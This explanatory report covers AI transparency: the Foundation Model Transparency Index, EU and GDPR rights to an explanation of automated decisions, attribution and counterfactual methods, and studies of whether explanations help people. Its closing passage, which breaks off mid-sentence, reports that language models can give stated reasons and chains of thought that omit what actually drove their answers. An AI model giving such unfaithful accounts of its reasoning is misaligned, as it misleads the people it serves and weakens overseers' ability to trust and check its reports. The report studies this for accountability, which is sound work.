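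Relying on complaints is awkward when the summaries are vague, because a copyright holder needs some evidence before it can complain. For example, the press publisher Like Company is suing Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the case has reached the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that the questions about training were hypothetical, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users' questions. A publisher can observe a chatbot's answers, but it usually needs the developer's help to find out about training. The opinion does not bind the court, and the dispute is not about the summary, but a list of crawled domains is the kind of evidence such a publisher would want.

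### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, and companies do not have to cooperate with it. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score major developers on 100 indicators, giving a company one point for each indicator it satisfies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what counts as sufficient disclosure, and an example.

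The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators for the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. One of these requires a company to name the five main sources for a particular type of training data. The other indicators concern the model itself and what happens after its release. The researchers invited companies to submit a report, and if a company they wanted to score did not, they gathered its published information themselves. Companies could then clarify their practices and disclose more.

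The 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index averaged about 41 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Three companies that sell mainly to businesses, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how their models are used and how those models affect society. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

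Developers that published their models' parameters were not always open about other things. Among companies that release parameters, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average transparency score of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### How far the Index scores compare over time

The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025 (Wan and colleagues round it down to 40 in one place). The drop of almost a third in 2025 does not necessarily mean that companies disclosed that much less, because three other things changed at the same time.

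The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. They added subjects such as the use of customer data, merged some older indicators and raised the standard for others. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

The list of companies also changed. Four joined in 2025, and all scored poorly: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop from 58. Seven of those nine scored lower than in 2024, while IBM and Writer scored considerably higher.

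The scores also depend on how the researchers collect information. In 2023 they used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of that year's 21-point rise came from this change. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. A lower score can therefore reflect less effort on the report as well as less openness elsewhere, although refusing to take part also reduces transparency.

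Some of the decline in disclosure does not depend on how companies were scored. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which are large drops even under stricter indicators. There is therefore good evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 and that certain companies became more secretive, but the size of the decline across the industry is much less certain.

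The 2025 edition of the Index came out on 9 December 2025, before the EU could enforce its training summary requirement and before California's SB 53, a law on reporting by developers of advanced models, took effect. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the Index cannot yet show whether these laws have raised the scores.

### What a legal duty adds

In 2025 the OECD announced "growing transparency efforts" among AI developers, while the Index team reported a decline. Both statements can be true because the OECD read reports that organisations had chosen to write, and the Index team scored important companies whether or not they took part. Voluntary reports can show what a willing company is able to disclose, but they reveal little about companies that don't submit them.

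In December 2025, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data, according to Stanford HAI. A year later, both had published a training summary, though Midjourney's received a D for transparency. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines mattered more than the duty to publish one, which large developers had largely ignored for its first few months. But all of them faced the same deadline, so there is no comparison group to confirm this, and some may have needed time to prepare.

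Legal requirements have done less to improve the quality of disclosure. A company can complete every required field and still give the least informative answer it thinks the regulator will accept. The first filings under AB 2013, California's law on training data, were similarly general, according to *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026). The most detailed summaries in the EU came mostly from small projects whose purpose includes openness.

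Business customers may have more influence than the public over how much detail developers disclose. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies focused on business customers earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing their data, computing power and other resources. A bank buying a model can ask where the data came from and choose another supplier if it dislikes the answer. People using a free chatbot rarely do this. Four companies are too few to prove that customers caused the difference, and Wan and colleagues think that scores mainly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

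### Good disclosure and good conduct

A developer can score well on disclosure and still behave badly. One that copies millions of websites without permission and lists them all would earn more points for naming its sources than one that pays for all its data but keeps its suppliers secret. This is a reasonable way to measure transparency, because critics can challenge the first developer only if they know what it did. It becomes a problem when a buyer or journalist treats the score as proof of ethical conduct.

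The training summary also leaves out much of what affects people who never use the model directly. A company building a CV-screening tool could choose the language model with the best-graded summary and still not know whether the model marks down applicants with career gaps, because the form has no field for test results. A developer's Hiroshima report might describe tests for bias but could omit the results.

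Disclosure is better evidence of conduct when outsiders can check it. Bogen and colleagues recommend that Hiroshima reports state which parts an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review, when it took place and what it found. Developers earn credit on the Index for going further and letting outside parties such as auditors examine their training data, which only IBM did in 2025.

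## The right to an explanation of an individual decision

People cannot learn from model reports or training summaries why a company refused them a job, a loan or a phone contract. Two EU laws give them a right to ask. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions that computers make with little or no human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of certain AI systems, but it probably has almost no practical effect yet.

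### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In effect, the article bans such decisions unless a contract with the person makes them necessary, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

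Article 22 does not mention explanations. The closest provision to a right to an explanation is Article 15(1)(h), part of the right to see one's own data. A person can ask the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, whether it makes automated decisions covered by Article 22. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences for that person. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without a request, normally around the time it obtains the data.

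*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) concluded that people had no legal right to the reasons for a particular decision. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which can help courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties. Legislators left explanations out of the binding safeguards in Article 22. Article 15 also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision to explain. On this reading, a credit agency could comply by describing in general terms how its scoring worked.

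Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017, that to be meaningful, information must at least enable people to exercise their rights. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what counted against her, so it helps her little to learn that an agency considers "payment history and address".

In *Right to explanation*, Radtke adds an argument from the structure of the GDPR. A controller can give only general information in advance, but by the time someone makes a request under Article 15, it knows what it decided and can be specific. If it could answer with the same general description, the person would learn nothing beyond the notice they had already received.

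### The SCHUFA judgment

Credit scoring raised another difficulty, because one company often calculates the score and another refuses the customer. The credit agency could say that it had only supplied a number and had made no decision, while the bank or phone company could say that it did not know how the score was calculated.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The agency can then no longer avoid giving an explanation by saying that its client made the decision.

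The same reasoning could help a job candidate, although SCHUFA concerned credit and a court would first have to extend it to hiring. If a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 50 without opening their CVs, a court could treat the score as the decision even though a person sent the rejections. Article 22 would probably not apply if the recruiter reads every CV and often departs from the scores.

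### The refused phone contract

A judgment arising from a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month largely settled the dispute over explanations. An Austrian operator refused to let a customer, identified by the courts only as CK, take out or extend the contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

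The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell CK anything more because the rest was a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not allow her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency had to provide meaningful information or at least properly explain why it could not.

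That ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court.

The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's minimum list included:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
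- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The court had reason to want such checks because it saw clear signs that the agency had told CK something untrue. The score she received indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR required the agency to explain. The CJEU waited until it had decided SCHUFA, then answered on 27 February 2025.

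### What the Court of Justice decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and of its result. Its main argument was that this explanation serves people's right to contest such decisions, which they cannot use properly if they do not understand the reasons.

The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "meaningful" information, the Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasise usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The judges used both words in their test, which requires the controller to explain "the procedure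 and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

The controller must give the explanation concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not follow either. A controller cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

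If the agency had withheld the assessment that the phone company used, CK could obtain it through her ordinary right to see her data. The agency would also have to explain how it arrived at that assessment and why it contradicted the score it had sent her.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person asking may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company can therefore no longer decide for itself whether secrecy justifies withholding an explanation, whereas under the OECD principles it can decide for itself that an explanation is not feasible.

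The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute. According to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court must resolve the case in line with the judgment, which also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

### Two possible answers to the customer

The judges did not write a model explanation. The two letters below are invented, including the figures, but they show how much the right depends on what a company chooses to write. The vague one might read:

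> Dear customer,
>
> We use automated processing, including profiling, to assess creditworthiness. Our system applies a recognised statistical method to socio-demographic and payment data and gives each factor an appropriate weight. The resulting score estimates how likely a person is to meet their payment obligations. Businesses may consider this score when deciding whether to offer a contract, and a low score may lead to a refusal. You have the right to request human intervention, express your point of view and contest the decision.

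This letter includes something on each item listed in Article 15(1)(h), and it lists the rights in Article 22. But the agency could send the same letter to every customer. CK would not know which fact to dispute, so she could reply only that she disagreed. The letter would almost certainly fail the CJEU's test, because she could not tell which of her data the agency had used.

A specific letter could be almost as short:

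> Dear CK,
>
> On 4 March we gave you a score of 48 out of 100. The phone company automatically refuses anyone with a score below 55.
>
> We used your address history and our records of unpaid bills. A debt collector told us that you had not paid a bill of €86 from May 2023, and this lowered your score by 12 points. Without that bill you would have scored 60, and the phone company would have accepted you. You have also lived at your address for only eight months. After two years there you would have scored 5 points more, which would not have been enough on its own.
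>
> The "very good" rating we sent you earlier came from a different calculation, which leaves out unpaid bills. The phone company did not use it.
>
> We enclose a copy of the data. If you have paid the bill, or it was not yours, please send proof to Ms Gruber, who can correct your score. She will reply within 14 days and tell the phone company about any change.

CK now has something to contest. She could show a receipt or prove that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. She could also accept that the bill was hers and argue that a single debt of €86 is a poor reason to refuse a contract for €10 a month. The agency has revealed a few point values but not its formula.

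Even with this letter, CK could not confirm that the bill lowered her score by 12 points. Someone with access to the scoring system could check by removing the bill, running the calculation again and seeing whether the score rose to 60. The data protection authority has the power to demand the information needed for this check, but CK does not.

### Whether the judgment helps people contest decisions

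Ljubiša Metikoš, who researches explanation rights at the University of Amsterdam, called the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" in a post titled *Dun & Bradstreet*. He expanded on his objections in a later column, *A Procedural Sedative* (Metikoš, 2025), arguing that companies can now use explanations to calm people without giving them a real way to challenge a decision. Research on procedural justice suggests that explanations can have this effect, because people may value a considerate procedure even when they have no influence on the outcome.

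Metikoš argues that the law provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". He reads the judgment as excluding technical material such as formulas and training data, which lets the company choose what it explains. A company that has made a mistake has an obvious reason to leave it out. He adds that some models are so opaque that different technical methods of explaining them give contradictory answers.

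That overstates the law. The CJEU required the company to explain the principles "actually applied", and specifically the assessment behind the refusal, so a false explanation would not comply. Metikoš's argument about proof is stronger. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check its accuracy. The CJEU confirmed that she could check her personal data, but it did not give her the formula or the comparison scores that the expert thought she needed to check the explanation.

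They did not rule out such disclosure either. They held that the "mere communication" of a formula was insufficient, which leaves room for an authority to require the formula as well as a plain explanation. Radtke similarly thinks national courts must consider limited disclosure, for example to the judge alone, if someone needs the algorithm to assess what a company has said. This would make the explanation easier to verify, but only for people willing to go to court.

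Metikoš also expects companies to use the new trade secrets procedure to delay cases, because data protection authorities are already overworked. CK's case gives this concern some support. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €120 a year. Later cases should be quicker, because the CJEU has now settled legal questions that took up part of that time. But few people would wait even one year for a phone contract, and each new claim of secrecy will still require an official or a judge to read technical documents.

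Others see the judgment as progress. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a European consumer law blog, notes that people in most EU countries could already see the data in their credit reports, but agencies refused to reveal how they weighted it. Consumers still have no automatic right to the weights, but the post describes compulsory disclosure to an authority as a first step because agencies can no longer keep the weights entirely secret.

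Radtke thinks the judgment settles, at least for now, that the GDPR contains a right to explanation. He also notes that the judges treated the ability to contest a decision as an individual right, although Article 22(3) could have been read as only requiring companies to set up a procedure. Lawyers who had represented Dun & Bradstreet in the case advised companies on their firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that they could no longer simply invoke trade secrets to deny people information, though they would not have to disclose the algorithm itself.

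CK is better off than under the Austrian rule, which let the agency refuse to explain its method by saying it was secret. The judgment helps her most if the mistake is in her data, such as a bill listed as unpaid that she has already paid. It helps much less if the system is unfair, for example because it gives lower scores to everyone in her district. She would need other people's results to show that, and the CJEU did not give her a right to see them.

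### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act has its own right to an explanation, which differs from the GDPR's in several ways. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the first paragraph of Article 86.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A person subject to the decision | A person subject to the decision who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
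| Who must answer | The controller, which can be the agency that calculated a score | The deployer that took the decision |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Those based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except in critical infrastructure |
| How serious | Legal or similarly significant effects | Legal or similarly significant effects |
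| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| In effect from | May 2018 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 at the earliest in practice |

Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter sees an AI tool's score for a job candidate, reads her CV in full and then rejects her, the GDPR right would probably not apply, but Article 86 would require the employer to explain what part the score played and the main elements of the rejection. A candidate who learned that the recruiter had ranked her highly until seeing the score would have good reason to question the tool.

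Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke therefore thinks that, after the CJEU's judgment, it adds little to the GDPR beyond requiring companies to explain the AI system's role. He regards the two laws as covering almost the same decisions, because nearly any AI decision about a person involves automated processing of personal data. That seems to underestimate Article 86, since many employers and banks involve a person in their decisions, and the GDPR right may not apply if that person has real influence.

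Credit scores could be harder to fit under Article 86 than under the GDPR. Assessing people's credit is one of the uses listed in Annex III, but in CK's case the phone company made the decision while the credit agency ran the system. The phone company could argue that it had only bought a score and was not a deployer, and the agency could argue that it had not refused anyone. SCHUFA dealt with this problem under the GDPR, and a court may have to do the same for the AI Act.

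According to the Inside Privacy post, courts will probably take the CJEU's judgment into account when they interpret Article 86. That would suit the European consumer organisation BEUC, which asks in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for explanations that enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. Metikoš hopes courts will go further. He suggests that they could read the article as requiring companies to use models that people can understand directly, although he acknowledges that this would be a radical change in interpretation.

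Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned a guide for companies from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) includes a section on responding to requests.

### When Article 86 takes effect

The right to an explanation seems to have kept the AI Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, despite the 2026 amendment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX.

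But the right applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. An employer that received a request in December 2026 could reply that its hiring tool was not yet legally a high-risk system. The candidate could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

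The employer probably has the better argument, because the amended Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start. Read literally, it also exempts the companies that use those systems from Article 86. Every hiring tool and credit model in use in December 2026 is covered, so a private company could keep using one after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under the AI Act, as long as the system's design stays largely unchanged.

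The GDPR has no such exemption, so the age of the agency's software would not affect CK's rights. Someone refused by a largely automated system today should therefore make the request under Article 15. In June 2026 IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that the European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, and could adopt the final version by the end of the year.

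### The proposal to change the GDPR

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, in a separate part of its simplification programme. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would move away from the general ban in Article 22 and make automated decisions easier. It also objects to wider exceptions to companies' duty to tell people how their data is used.

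Such a change could affect explanations even if Article 15(1)(h) stayed the same, because that article uses Article 22 to define the decisions it covers. If companies could lawfully automate more decisions, more people would have to rely on an explanation and an appeal instead of objecting to the automation. A weaker duty to inform people would make explanations harder to obtain, since a person who does not know that a computer refused her is unlikely to ask how it decided.

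The governments of the member states appear to have resisted the Commission's changes to Article 22. Their negotiators received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), on 20 February 2026. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the draft seems to have dropped those changes. It was only a negotiating text, and the Council and the European Parliament must agree on the same wording before any amendment can become law.

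## Whether explanation methods can supply what the rules ask for

The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied" to a person's data, but it does not specify how to find them. Anyone can read these principles off a points table. For an opaque model, the company needs a method that works out the reasons afterwards, and the explanation it sends the customer can be no more accurate than that method.

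### The ISO/IEC specification and NIST's principles

ISO/IEC published the final version of TS 6254, its technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It first describes who needs an explanation and why, covering ten groups that include developers, users, auditors, authorities and the people a system affects. A developer may want to find faults, while a user may want to know how far to rely on an output. The specification then discusses explainability at each stage of a system's life, from planning to retirement. The part of a system that produces explanations needs its own development, testing and deployment.

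The rest of the document helps organisations match these needs to methods. It sorts methods by the expertise a reader needs, how complete and deep the explanations are, and whether they take the form of numbers, pictures, text or examples. It also separates "local" explanations of one decision from "global" explanations of a whole model. A rejected job candidate needs a local explanation in plain words, while an auditor who suspects that a hiring tool marks applicants down for career gaps would do better with a global one.

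TS 6254 offers guidance but sets no minimum score for an explanation. The ISO/IEC draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. If an explanation let a reader correctly predict 85 out of 100 decisions, the company, its customers or a regulator would have to judge whether that was enough. Few regulations define a sufficient explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate one, according to *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Toronto's Vector Institute.

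NIST had stated the aims more briefly four years earlier. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet these principles:

- Explanation: it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended readers can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
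- Knowledge limits: it operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer.

An explanation can be clear and sensible enough to satisfy the first two principles and still be false. Explanation accuracy, which researchers usually call faithfulness, rules this out. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision. A screening tool might rightly reject an unqualified candidate but give a false reason. It might also wrongly reject a good candidate and give the true reason, a career gap, which is more useful for accountability because it exposes the fault. Standard measures of decision accuracy already existed in 2021, but Phillips and colleagues reported that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

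### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are facts about a person, and the winnings are the points those facts add to a score.

Suppose a customer's income alone would add 20 points to her credit score, her payment history alone would add 10, and both together would add 40. How much each fact adds depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages each fact's contribution over every possible order.

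| Order | Income adds | Payment history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then payment history | 20 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Payment history, then income | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 15 |

For any number of factors n, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S is a set of factors that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is what those factors add to the score by themselves. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The formula multiplies the two brackets for each possible S and adds up the results.

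The shares, 25 and 15, are easy to report because they add up to the full 40 points. But 10 of those points arise only when both facts are present, and the formula splits them equally by convention. Without her payment history, the customer would lose 20 points, because her income alone is worth only 20, but she might read "payment history: 15 points" to mean that she would lose 15.

The calculation also needs a definition of "without income", since most models cannot run with a missing value. Programs usually substitute other people's incomes, and the choice of incomes affects the result. If a model gives one point per €1,000 of income, a salary of €30,000 lowers the score by 10 points compared with a salary of €40,000, but raises it by 10 compared with one of €20,000. Both statements are true, but a letter that gives only one of them, without the comparison, could mislead the customer about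 whether her salary counted against her.

Calculating the shares exactly also takes a lot of computation. Thirty factors form more than a billion sets, so programs normally test only a sample, which adds some error.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

To produce a counterfactual explanation for a refused customer with data x, a program looks for alternative data x′ that the model f would accept, and picks the closest:

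minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = accept.

The function d measures the distance between the real and the alternative data. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and a customer has 52. She would gain 2 points for every extra €1,000 of yearly income, 1 for every further month without a late payment, and 4 for every credit card she closed. She could reach 60 by earning €4,000 more a year, going eight more months without a late payment, or closing two cards. She could also earn €2,000 more and close one card.

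The "smallest" of these changes depends on how the lender weighs a month against €1,000 or a credit card. If each counts as one unit, closing two cards is the smallest change, but if closing a card counts as five units, the smallest is earning €4,000 more. Because the lender chooses the weights, it partly chooses the explanation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) deals with the risk that a company picks the explanation that suits it. A lender could reduce this risk by reporting several changes and leaving out impossible ones, such as being ten years younger.

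Counterfactual explanations suit accountability because anyone with access to the model can check them by running it again. A customer can also use them to see what to change before reapplying, provided the lender has not replaced the model by then. But they cover only cases similar to the one decided, so they would not reveal that the model gives lower scores to applicants from a whole district.

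### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain opaque ones. She argues that a separate explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it describes a decision the model did not make for one person in ten. Someone refused bail or a loan cannot tell whether the explanation they received is one of the incorrect ones.

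Rudin also disputes that a model must be opaque to be accurate. She finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and number of late payments. She suggests a rule barring opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Ramachandram and colleagues likewise recommend readable models whenever performance allows, and warn that post-hoc explanations can give people unwarranted confidence in an opaque system.

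Her argument is strong for credit scoring, where a table of points can serve as both the model and the explanation. It is weaker for photographs and free text, for which no short list of rules performs as well as a large neural network. A developer can sometimes divide the task, for example by using a language model to extract qualifications and dates from a CV and a points table to score them. The extraction would remain opaque, but the candidate could check the extracted facts and the employer could state exactly how they led to the score. A readable model can still be unfair, but a regulator could find the unfair rule, such as one that deducts points for career gaps.

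### When methods disagree about the same output

Data scientists often run more than one attribution method and get different answers, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem. *XALIGN* (2026) recounts that the practitioners Krishna's team interviewed described such disagreement as common in their work but had no streamlined way to make sense of it.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the same researchers compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the factors in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For example, if one method ranks the causes of a refusal as income, payments, account age and address, and another as payments, account age, income and address, the correlation is 0.4. A customer would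 see income listed as the main reason under one method and the third under the other.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that many of these comparisons are unfair because the methods calculate different quantities. Researchers should conclude that two methods disagree only after checking that both explain the same output, use the same comparison values and have small sampling errors. This defends the mathematics well, but it does not help a customer who receives a list of factors with no explanation of what the numbers measure. A company that relies on attribution should therefore choose its method and comparison values in advance and disclose them, so that it cannot pick the most convenient list after a complaint.

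*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make identical predictions can still differ in their attributions, so the reasons given for a decision can also depend on which model was used. This matters less legally, because the company has to explain the model it used. But it means that "your income was too low" describes one company's model, not a general truth about the customer's reliability.

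Post-hoc explanations can also mislead by design, and Phillips and colleagues include deliberate attacks on them in their review of explanation methods.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Lawmakers often expect explanations to help the people who use AI as well as those it affects. Experiments give little support to the idea that explanations help users spot bad outputs, for example when a recruiter is shown why a tool gave a low score.

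Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first, everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the same New York apartments, but only some saw the formula behind them, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely.

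The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced the apartment. Participants who could see this in the formula corrected the mistake less than those who saw only the price. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices. In another experiment, the difference almost disappeared when participants saw a message that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had distracted them. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better when they had made their own estimates before seeing the model.

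Newer evidence is slightly more favourable. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined experiments from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. Their advantage over people given AI advice alone was only 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from person to person, this smaller gain is less than one point.

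Even this may be too generous, because the weaker studies found larger effects.

| Studies or type of explanation | Gain over AI advice alone, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 |
| Example-based | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (not significant) |

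The differences between types of explanation were also not significant, so the table is not a reason to prefer attribution. Haag included only tasks in which people chose between fixed categories, and measured only accuracy.

Oversight matters most when the AI is wrong, and an average over all cases can hide what happens then. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results separately for right and wrong advice. Overall, adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

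One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research that found this and recommends making users take an active step, such as explaining why the AI might be wrong. That recommendation fits the apartment experiment in which people first committed to an estimate.

Some experiments find clear benefits. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that experts doing inspection tasks also performed better when heatmaps highlighted the relevant parts of an image. Results in medicine are mixed.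 Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Heatmaps may work well because they show an expert where to look, and she can then see for herself whether there is a defect. A recruiter who reads "low score because of limited experience" has to open the CV to check it. The rejected candidate may be better placed to spot a mistake. If a letter says she has two years' experience and she has six, she knows at once that it is wrong. These experiments tested people who make decisions with AI, so their weak results do not show that explanations are equally unhelpful to people who want to contest a decision.

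### Why a language model's stated reasons may be false

An employer could ask a language model why it rejected a candidate and receive a fluent answer, but that answer would be another output of the model, not a record of the calculations that produced the rejection. A model that has learned what rejection letters look like can write "insufficient experience" whether or not experience affected the decision. In ISO/IEC's terms, such an explanation would be a justification rather than a rationale.

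Many models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model reads it while writing the rest, but it can also omit other influences. Training may encourage such omissions, since developers often reward a model for reaching the right answer whether or not the written reasoning reflects how it got there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy stayed the same.

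Researchers can test for omissions by planting an influence that they know about:

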